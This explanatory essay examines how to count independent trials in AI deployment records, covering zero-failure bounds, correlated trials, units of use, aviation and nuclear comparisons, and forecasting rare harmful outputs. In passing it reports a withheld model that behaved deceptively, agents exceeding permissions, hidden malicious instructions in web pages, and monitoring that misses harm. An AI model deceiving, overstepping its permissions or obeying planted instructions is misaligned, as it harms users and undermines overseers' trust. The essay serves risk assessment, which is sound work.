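# What counts as an independent trial in AI deployment records

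## What does a record without failures prove, and why must the trials be independent?

A deployment record is the history of what an AI system did while people were using it. For the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, that record includes billions of conversations. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. None of these conversations has ended in a catastrophe. People who think the danger from AI is small often cite this as evidence, much as an airline might cite decades without a crash.

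Those billions of conversations took place with only a few dozen models, because everyone who uses a given model is talking to a copy of the same software. Someone who treats each conversation as a separate test can conclude that catastrophe occurs in fewer than one conversation in hundreds of millions. Someone who applies the same formula but treats each model as one test has only a few dozen tests, and the absence of failures in those tests is compatible with a failure chance of nearly one in ten per model.

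A trial here is one occasion on which the failure in question could have happened. An exposure unit is whatever someone counts to measure how much use a record covers, such as conversations, hours of use or model versions, and it may or may not be a trial. A clean record is a record of use in which nobody has observed the failure, although it may have occurred unnoticed.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have to make the same choice of unit and defend it, because the software doesn't determine the unit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use "execution" for any set of actions that an assessor can regard as one unit of the software's operation. The unit might be one demand to shut down for a reactor protection system, or one mile for a self-driving car.

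### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the failure has probability p on every trial, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on any other. A single trial passes without failure with probability 1 − p. All n trials pass with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians customarily draw the line at 5%: they rule out any value of p under which a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The highest value that survives is the solution of

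(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut doctors call the rule of three.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

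The shortcut is rough at ten trials, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which covers first tests of new therapies on a handful of patients, uses the exact formula. An assessor can also use the formula to work out how many trials a given level of assurance requires. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 trials without a failure for a bound below 10%, 299 for a bound below 1% and 2,995 for a bound below 0.1%. It requires the trials to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

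The 95% describes the testing procedure. A system whose failure probability is worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. The 95% is not the probability that p lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a judgement of how likely the various values of p were before testing began.

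Medicine has used the rule for decades, mostly to warn against treating zero observed events as zero risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, directed this warning at surgeons who reported zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon with a hundred uneventful operations has shown only that the risk is probably below 3%, and 3% would be a high rate for an injury as serious as a severed bile duct. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same article notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

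The upper bound is a ceiling, but people take it for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when someone uses them in later predictions or decisions. The warning applies to AI as much as to drugs. If a few dozen models without failures give a bound near one in ten, the count alone cannot rule out that one model in ten is dangerous, but the true figure could be zero.

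Calculating the bound also requires n, the number of independent trials, and published AI results do not always supply a usable one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared cases in which AI developers had reported zero or nearly zero events. OpenAI's result covered repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's covered a set of challenges with thirty attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n. If a report gives 0% with neither a denominator nor a rounding rule, a reader cannot tell whether there were exactly zero events.

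Even a complete count of trials doesn't show what each trial tested. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests of whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can carry out a dangerous task with several steps. Evaluators often test each step separately. Suppose the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. The forty failed attempts support that claim for deployments of up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only up to 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

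### What independence means

The main step in deriving the bound is multiplying (1 − p) by itself. This is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that knowing how one came out would not change the odds on another.

Suppose a bank wants to know how often a mint mistakenly strikes a coin with two heads. One clerk tosses a single coin a thousand times and gets tails about half the time. This coin is certainly sound, but the clerk has learned very little about the mint, because a thousand tosses of one coin are one trial of the mint, and the upper bound on the failure rate after one clean trial is 95%. Another clerk also makes a thousand observations, but checks a different coin each time and finds a tail on every one. That clerk can put the mint's rate of two-headed coins below about 0.3%.

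Real coins show a similar but smaller effect. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 tosses to test a prediction from physics that a tossed coin lands slightly more often on the side that faced up at the start. The coins landed on that side in about 50.8% of tosses. If every toss counts as independent, the 95% interval runs from 50.6% to 50.9%. But only 48 people tossed the coins, and their results differed. One person's coins landed on the starting side 49% of the time, and another's did so 60% of the time. When the analysis allowed for differences between people, the interval widened to 50.5% to 51.5%. About 40,000 independent tosses would give an interval of that width.

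The same tosses also answered the more familiar question of whether coins favour heads. The researchers found no sign that coins differed from one another in this respect, and the interval stayed at 0.498 to 0.502. The grouping of the data therefore removed a lot of information about the earlier question but almost none about this one, so whether trials count as independent depends on the question as well as the data.

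Dependence between tests can weaken the evidence much more when the record is clean. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters: x, the probability that the software fails on a given test, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed directly by another failure. When λ equals x, the tests are independent, and a clean record of n tests has probability (1 − x)^n, as before. When λ equals 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so a clean record has probability 1 − x, whatever n is.

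Their example is the safety-protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in England, for which assessors used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, 99% confidence in that target takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, because a system that just missed the target would have about a 1% chance of handling them all. If nine failures in ten were followed by another failure, their formula gives the same system a 63% chance. With complete dependence, the chance is 99.99% however many tests are run.

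Complete dependence is an extreme, and independence is a fair assumption for some systems. Salako and Zhao give the example of equipment that rarely has to act and returns to the same starting state after each use. They also describe why failures cluster in other systems. A self-driving car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, or an error may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely.

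An assessor will usually be unsure which case applies, and even a small doubt matters. In the nuclear example, Salako and Zhao gave a hypothetical assessor a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated, then calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with that suspicion. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose, peaked, and then fell towards zero. It fell because a very long clean run is hard to get from independent tests unless the software is nearly perfect, but easy to get from tests that all share one outcome. This is a worst case, because the calculation places the doubt wherever it lowers confidence most. The effect is also weaker if the assessor believes the software may contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the cautious and ordinary calculations agree much better in that case.

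Trials can also be dependent because they share one hidden circumstance, even if no trial affects another. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a dangerous task with two steps, where tests suggest that the agent manages each step one time in a hundred. If the steps are independent, it manages both one time in 10,000. But if something fixed at the start of the deployment makes the agent either succeed at every attempt or fail at every attempt, it completes the task one time in a hundred. Tests of the single steps give the same results in both cases. A single fault or circumstance that makes many units fail together in this way is called a common cause.

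### Two questions about one record

Like the two clerks, people who argue from AI deployment records are answering different questions: how often this model fails, and how often this way of making models produces a dangerous one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten comes out of training with a dangerous flaw, that a flawed model fails once in a thousand conversations, and that the other nine never fail. A company releases one model, which completes a million conversations without a failure. This is excellent evidence on the first question. A flawed model would have had practically no chance of producing that record, so this one is almost certainly sound. For this model, the million conversations can be a million independent trials.

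The same record is almost no help in answering the second question. A company would see a clean record like this nine times in ten if one in ten of its models were flawed, and half the time if half were flawed. After the first 10,000 of the million conversations, a flawed model would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of still looking clean, so the company already knew which kind of model it had. The other 990,000 conversations added almost nothing to what it knew about its training methods.

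The first question matters when deciding whether to keep using a model for the kind of work it has been doing, and the second when deciding whether to release the next model, because that is a new model, like another coin from the same mint.

### How much is a dependent trial worth?

Between full independence and complete dependence lies a range, and the usual measure of a position on it is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It describes how alike the outcomes within one group are. At 0 they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and at 1 they are all the same. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define it as the share of all the variation that lies between groups:

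ρ = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The study's groups were 73 medical practices in and around Vermont. In an AI deployment record, the natural groups are models, and each group's members are that model's conversations.

The correlation shows how much precision a grouped sample loses. Take m outcomes from one group, each with variance σ², and average them. If they are independent, the average has variance σ²/m. If every pair has correlation ρ, then each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the sum. Dividing the sum by m to get the average divides its variance by m², which leaves

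(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is the amount by which grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. The design effect stays close to 1 when both the groups and ρ are small (*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*), but with large groups it can be large even when ρ looks negligible. For ρ = 0.01, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect of 1.09 with 10 observations per group, about 2 with 100, and about 11 with 1,000.

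In the Vermont data, ρ varied widely between outcomes within the same groups. The median over 112 measurements was 0.0185. ρ was below 0.001 for arthritis, since a patient's choice of doctor has little to do with arthritis. It was 0.288 for whether the patient had received a routine kidney test on time, because that depends largely on how the practice is run. The kidney figure came from 8,808 patients, about 120 to a practice, which gives a design effect of about 35. For that outcome, the 8,808 patients therefore provide about as much information as 250 independent ones.

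If all the observations come from a single group, the effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would carry as much information, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A million conversations with one model, at ρ = 0.01, give 1,000,000 / 10,001, or about 100. More conversations hardly help:

| Conversations with one model (n) | Effective number of trials at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 |
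| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100 |

If a group contains n trials with correlation ρ between them, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials. As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Only new groups can raise the ceiling, which is k/ρ for k equally large groups.

These effective numbers apply to the second question, about models in general. A million conversations can still be a million trials of the particular model that held them. In the illustration with one flawed model in ten, ρ is only about 0.0009, because even a flawed model nearly always behaves well, but the ceiling is still about 1,100 trials, however many million conversations the record contains. Estimating ρ requires comparing groups, so it can't be done with a record from a single model.

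The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare. It describes the precision of an average, but the zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, which can differ widely between two processes with the same ρ. For example, if one model has a million clean conversations and ρ is again 0.01, treating them as 100 independent trials gives a bound of about 3% on the average failure probability across models. If failure rates vary across models according to a beta distribution (a standard smooth curve for quantities between 0 and 1), almost every model fails often enough for a million conversations to reveal it, and the bound falls to about 0.3%. If there are only two kinds of model, one that never fails and one that fails at a fixed rate, a clean record shows only that this model is the kind that never fails, and the bound rises to about 16%. The difference between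 0.3% and 16% comes entirely from the assumption about how models vary, which no number of conversations with one model can test.

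## In what units can the use of an AI system be counted?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on one problem in AI safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum, working more than 800 hours in total. Suppose someone wants to know how often such an agent deletes data it should have left alone, and none of the nine did so. The zero-failure bound is 95% if the whole project is one trial, 28% if each agent is a trial, and about 0.4% if each hour is a trial. Even the nine agents may not be independent trials, since one agent's mistaken post on the forum could have misled the others.

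The usual units for counting use in a deployment record are, from smallest to largest, the token, the conversation or agent run, the user-hour, the instance, the model version and the model generation.

### Tokens, conversations and agent runs

A token is a word or a piece of one, and a language model writes its answers one token at a time. Companies keep exact counts because they charge by the token for use of their APIs, the interfaces through which other firms' software calls a model. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) gave about 22 billion tokens a minute for Google's APIs in July, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by late October. OpenAI gave more than 15 billion a minute for its APIs earlier in the year, when GPT-5.4 was its current model. The largest published total is Google's figure for all its products, more than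 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, which *Google I/O 2026* (eWeek, 2026) described as a sevenfold rise in a year.

These token totals can grow much faster than the number of questions people ask. When Google announced an earlier total of 1.3 quadrillion, The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort. One reason is that newer models work through intermediate steps before they answer, a technique that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. The same question can therefore use many times as many tokens as before.

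The token is a suitable unit for counting faults that can occur at any step of a computation, such as a hardware error that corrupts a number. Most failures people worry about span many tokens. Instructions for making a poison, for example, take hundreds. These tokens are not independent trials, because each one depends on those before it. If the first twenty tokens of an answer are a refusal, the next twenty probably continue it.

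The conversation is a more natural unit for failures that happen per request, such as dangerous medical advice. Companies publish user counts more often than conversation counts, but a user count gives a minimum for the number of conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each of them has at least one conversation a week, there are at least 1.2 billion conversations a week, and the real number is probably several times higher.

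User counts are a poor guide to how fast a record grows. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day than they did at first, according to an OpenAI post relayed by TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The number of messages can therefore rise while the number of users stays the same. Companies also count users over different periods. Google's figure of one billion for its Gemini app is monthly, so it includes people who open the app once a month, most of whom would be missing from any one weekly count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that the company's most detailed published data, its Signals series, covers only individual plans and excludes accounts that employers pay for.

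When a model works as an agent, the closest equivalent to a conversation is an agent run, one continuous attempt at a task using tools. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the September event, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 35 million weekly users for its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. By the same reasoning as for conversations, that means at least 35 million runs a week.

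A run is a suitable unit for failures that develop over the course of a task, such as an agent exceeding its permissions to get past an obstacle. But runs vary widely in size and are getting longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also giving more work to models they already had. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Counting runs gives a task of that length the same weight as a two-minute correction.

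A single run can also mix safe and risky work. In a study of what people use Claude Code for, Anthropic assigned each session to whichever of nine kinds of work described it best. A session spent mostly on planning, with a few minutes of changes to a live system at the end, would be counted as planning, even though only those few minutes matter for many failures.

### User-hours and instances

Hours are a good unit for failures that become more likely the longer a system runs or a person is exposed to it, such as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot or a slow data leak from a badly configured agent. Companies rarely publish hours. OpenAI has said only that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, and four times as much as on all other AI apps combined. Both ratios can be right only if the next largest app accounts for nearly all the time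 spent on ChatGPT's rivals.

If we assume that each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spends ten minutes a week on it, their total use is about 200 million hours a week. Hours are harder to interpret for agents, because an agent can work while its user is asleep, and one user can run several at once. In Anthropic's research project, 800 agent-hours might have taken only a few hours of human attention.

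An instance is one running copy of a model, so counting instances is like counting the planes in an airline's fleet. This count suits faults that can affect one copy without affecting the others, such as a stolen password or a misconfigured sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Developers don't regularly publish how many instances are running, and the number would depend on what they counted as an instance. One copy loaded onto a group of chips can serve many users at once, so there are far fewer loaded copies than conversations in progress.

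Token counts allow a crude estimate of how many conversations or runs are in progress at once. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute is about 530 million a second. If a model processes 100 tokens a second in each conversation or run, about 5 million are in progress at once. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, because models read text much faster than they write it.

All instances of a model version have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The comparison with a fleet is misleading in this respect, because aircraft of the same design become less alike as they age, each with its own history of hard landings, repairs and worn parts.

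### Model versions and generations

The model version is the unit for failures of design, such as a harmful tendency that training put into the weights. Developers announce their versions, so anyone can count them, and there have been a few dozen at the frontier. It is hard to decide what counts as a separate version, because a developer may release a large and a small model under one name, or change the safeguards around a model without changing its weights.

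A list of released versions also leaves out the ones that developers held back. For example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had behaved deceptively, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Engadget cited on the day of OpenAI's September event. OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at that event, so a count of releases includes Sol but not Astra. That count is right for measuring how safe released models are, given that developers screen them first, but it leaves out some of the most important cases for measuring how often training produces a model with a dangerous flaw.

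A model generation is a group of versions that share a base model or a major step in training. It is a useful unit for failures that come from a training method, or from a level of ability that earlier models lacked. Nobody publishes an agreed count, and product names are little help because a company can give a modest update a new number. Any reasonable count is small, so deciding whether to count one more generation can noticeably change the bound. Five generations without a failure give a bound of 45%, and six give 39%.

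### One record, seven answers

The table shows the zero-failure bound that each count would give if its units were independent trials and none had ended in the failure in question. No company publishes all the counts, so the figures come from different companies. Counts of the smaller units cover one week, except the count of instances, which is for a single moment. The figures for versions and generations are round numbers for the whole record so far.

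| Unit | Count | Basis | Bound if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 320 trillion | Google's APIs, October 2026 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Conversation | 1.2 billion or more | ChatGPT's weekly users, one conversation each | 1 in 400 million |
| Agent run | 35 million or more | Weekly users of OpenAI's agent products, one run each | 1 in 12 million |
| User-hour | 200 million | ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed ten minutes each | 1 in 67 million |
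| Instance | 5 million | Google's APIs, assumed 100 tokens a second each | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Model version | 30 | Illustrative, whole record | 1 in 11 |
| Model generation | 5 | Illustrative, whole record | 1 in 2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by almost fourteen orders of magnitude. Part of that gap is harmless because a conversation contains many tokens, so any failure must be rarer per token than per conversation, just as a speed is a smaller number in miles per second than in miles per hour. In every row, the bound multiplied by the count is about three or a little less, so whichever unit people choose, they should expect at most about three failures if the same amount of use happens again in the same way.

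The choice of unit matters when the future differs from the past. Suppose a company gives a new model version to a thousand testers, who have one conversation each. An analyst who counts conversations as trials will put the chance of a failure during the test at no more than 1 in 400,000, but one who counts versions can only say that the chance of a dangerous flaw in the new model is below 1 in 11. If use of the existing models doubles instead, and nobody releases a new one, the first analyst will expect up to twice as many failures a week, while the second analyst's estimate will stay the same.

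### Flight hours, departures and reactor-years

Older industries have faced the same choice, and several use more than one unit. Aviation engineers assess an aircraft's systems in flight hours because pumps, computers and sensors can fail at any time while running. US and European regulators require manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

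No manufacturer could show this from a record of flying without failures, because it would take three billion hours and the world's airliners together fly only some tens of millions of hours a year. Manufacturers instead analyse how each part can fail and what would follow. ChatGPT's users, at ten minutes a week each, would pass three billion hours in fifteen weeks. Those hours aren't equivalent to flight hours, because passengers' lives depend on the aircraft's systems throughout a flight, while a chatbot helping with homework has few chances to do anything irreversible.

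The airline industry mostly counts departures in its accident statistics. Most fatal accidents happen around take-off and landing, and a flight has one of each whether it lasts one hour or fourteen. If analysts counted accidents per hour, airlines that fly long routes would look safer than they are. Boeing's annual summary of jet accidents therefore gives rates per million departures.

The nuclear industry counts in reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A reactor's core needs cooling all the time, even after a shutdown, so the danger depends on how many reactors there are and how long they run. But reactor-years don't suit every part of a plant. The assessors of the Sizewell B protection system set their target per demand, because the system is there to shut the reactor down, and people can tell whether it works only when a shutdown is demanded.

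The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, melted the cores of five reactors. That is one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. The two rates differ because three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled cooling at all three. An engineer who treated those three as independent failures would overestimate how often accidents start and underestimate how far one can spread.

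### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018 one crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the oncoming air gave false readings. Software called MCAS, which relied on one such sensor at a time, then repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

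Airlines had flown the MAX roughly 500,000 times before regulators grounded it. Two of those flights crashed, a rate of four per million, which is many times the average for jets of that decade. Still, only one flight in 250,000 crashed, and after the first accident people could see it as a single tragedy in a long run of safe flights.

If we count designs instead, there was only one, and all of the nearly 400 aircraft in service shared its fatal flaw. The safe flights were almost no evidence that the design was safe, because on nearly all of them the sensor worked and MCAS had no false reading to act on. Investigators know of three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS. Two of them crashed. On the other, flown in the same aircraft the evening before the first crash, the crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving. The record of what this design did when the sensor failed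 is therefore two crashes in three trials.

Both counts were accurate, and each was useful for a different decision. A passenger deciding whether to board needed the rate per flight, which was low. A regulator deciding whether the aircraft should fly had to consider the design, because the same flaw would keep causing crashes until it was fixed. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, but the second crash happened before the correction was ready.

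The length of the MAX's record also depended on whether it counted as a new design. The US regulator had approved it by amending the certificate issued for the original 737 in the 1960s. The 737 family had half a century of flights behind it, while the MAX alone had a record of 17 months before its first crash. The older 737s didn't have MCAS, so their flights were no evidence about this failure. Some of the old record would have counted for a failure of the wing or the landing gear, where the MAX had more in common with its predecessors.

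### The missing denominator

These rates can be calculated for aviation because countries investigate and report serious accidents under international rules, and airlines record every departure. For AI, harms and use are recorded in separate places and can seldom be matched. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm, mostly from the press. A press report might describe a man who lost his savings to a scammer who used a chatbot. It will rarely include which version the scammer used, and it can't show how many other people used the same version that month without harming anyone.

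Bengio and colleagues similarly find many documented cases of scams, fraud, blackmail and faked intimate images, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe such harms are. Without the amount of use, which is the denominator of any failure rate, it can be unclear whether the rate is rising or falling. Suppose the incidents linked to a company's models triple in a year in which its token count rises sevenfold, as Google's did. Incidents per token have then fallen by more than half. But if most of the extra tokens came from models that write more before they answer, and the number of conversations only doubled, incidents per conversation have risen by half.

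Some use never enters any company's count. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a private computer. If a fraudster does this, a database may record the harm, but no usage figure will include the conversations that produced it.

The companies' own totals, such as Altman's 1.2 billion weekly users, have the opposite problem: they provide a denominator without a matching count of failures. OpenAI can see its traffic, but a user who follows bad medical advice and falls ill may never tell the company. Dividing the incidents in a public database by a company's user total will usually make the failure rate look too low, because the database misses many failures and most of the use behind the total had nothing to do with them.

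### When a unit counts as a trial

The 737 MAX case suggests that a unit should count as a trial only if its outcome could have differed from that of other units for reasons relevant to the failure. Two MAX flights on the same day count as two trials of how often sensors fail, because a sensor might fail on one flight and not the other. But they count as only one trial of whether the design was sound, because MCAS would have relied on a faulty sensor on either flight.

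Most units of AI use differ from one another in some way, but only differences relevant to the failure count in this test. Say one person asks for a soup recipe and another for help with a tax form, and the model gives them quite different answers. If the failure is a factual error, these are separate trials, because the model may know more about soup than about tax. If the failure is a hidden tendency that only a rare kind of request would reveal, neither conversation is a trial, because both would pass whether or not the model had the tendency. When outcomes are partly free to differ, each unit is worth a fraction of a trial. For two conversations with the same model, that fraction depends on how much the model's behaviour varies from one conversation to the next, which researchers can measure.

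## Are conversations with the same model separate trials?

Two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers. For each token of an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The picks in one conversation don't affect the picks in another, so the two conversations would be separate trials if nothing else connected them.

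Two conversations with the same model can be connected in three ways: they use the same weights, they may share circumstances, such as instructions or tools, and in some systems one instance can pass information to another.

### Weights, circumstances and contact

After users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that nothing had changed. On his weblog, Willison quotes him explaining that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which never changes. Any fault in that file is therefore present in every conversation, although most conversations don't trigger it.

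*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, allows for such a fault. It says that training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. It also recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message before deciding how to answer, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". For this reason, it says Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. A model that misjudges a type of request will probably do so for most of the people who make it.

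Shared circumstances can have the same effect as shared weights. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. If a shop's system prompt contains the wrong refund policy, every customer who asks about refunds will hear it. Agents can also use the same faulty tool, or read the same web page in which someone has hidden malicious instructions.

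Conversations can also share a faulty check. If a company's monitoring software misses a certain kind of harm, it will miss it in every conversation, and the record will show no sign of it. According to Salako and Zhao, the reasons unreliable software can appear to pass every test include undetected failures and tests that were all unusually easy.

In most ordinary chats, instances of the same model have no contact with each other. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay on Anthropic's document, points out that different instances have separate contexts and no common memory. But developers choose whether to keep instances separate, and in an Anthropic research project they let nine Claude agents share a forum.

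Instances of the same model share weights, so they may make the same mistake even when they are kept apart. Similarly, two students in separate rooms can't copy from each other, but they may give the same wrong answer if they learned from the same faulty textbook.

### Elicitation probability

Because a model's answers are partly random, a query that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour from a given model. A researcher can estimate this probability by putting the same query to the model many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. A single answer reveals very little about it. A query that produces a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly look safe on the first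 attempt, as will one that does so once in a billion.

Suppose that people send n queries, with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The chance that all of them pass is again a product, with a factor of 1 − pᵢ for each query, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means "multiply together for every query". If all the pᵢ are equal, the product becomes (1 − p)^n, the expression behind the zero-failure bound.

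Even a very rare harmful answer becomes likely over enough queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They expect a harmful answer every day. The average is one a day, but some days will have two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

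The formula is correct for conversations that share weights and circumstances if the pᵢ are known. A flaw in the weights only raises the elicitation probabilities of many queries together. Contact between agents is different because a failure in one run can change the probabilities in others still in progress.

In practice, nobody knows the pᵢ, so an analyst has to infer them from a record. Sharing a model matters for this inference. A safe answer to one query is evidence about another only to the extent that their elicitation probabilities are related.

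### Forecasting failures that testing missed

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it, and people then send it billions. Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures at the larger scale from tests in which nothing had gone wrong. They used each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a failure. A test can return a thousand safe answers whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability is one in ten or one in ten billion, but the danger in deployment is much greater in the first case.

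The method estimates how the elicitation probability of the riskiest query grows as the number of queries rises. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. To predict Q(n) for numbers larger than the test, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out probabilities that would otherwise be crowded together near zero. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ lies close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

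ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

Because a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example where that factor is two.

| One query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability (Q) |
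|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures, because even the riskiest query would fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the developer could predict from the top two rows alone that a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one that fails more than one time in ten.

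To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse requests. They gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most experiments they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's calculations without generating thousands of answers. They fitted the straight line to the ten highest scores among 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then compared its predictions with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

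The predicted maximum was within a factor of ten of the real one in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions were badly wrong. With 900 test queries and a deployment a hundred times larger, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

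The researchers also used the formula above to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer. Their forecasts, made from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance was sometimes high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. In such a case, someone who kept asking would eventually get a harmful answer without finding a clever way to ask.

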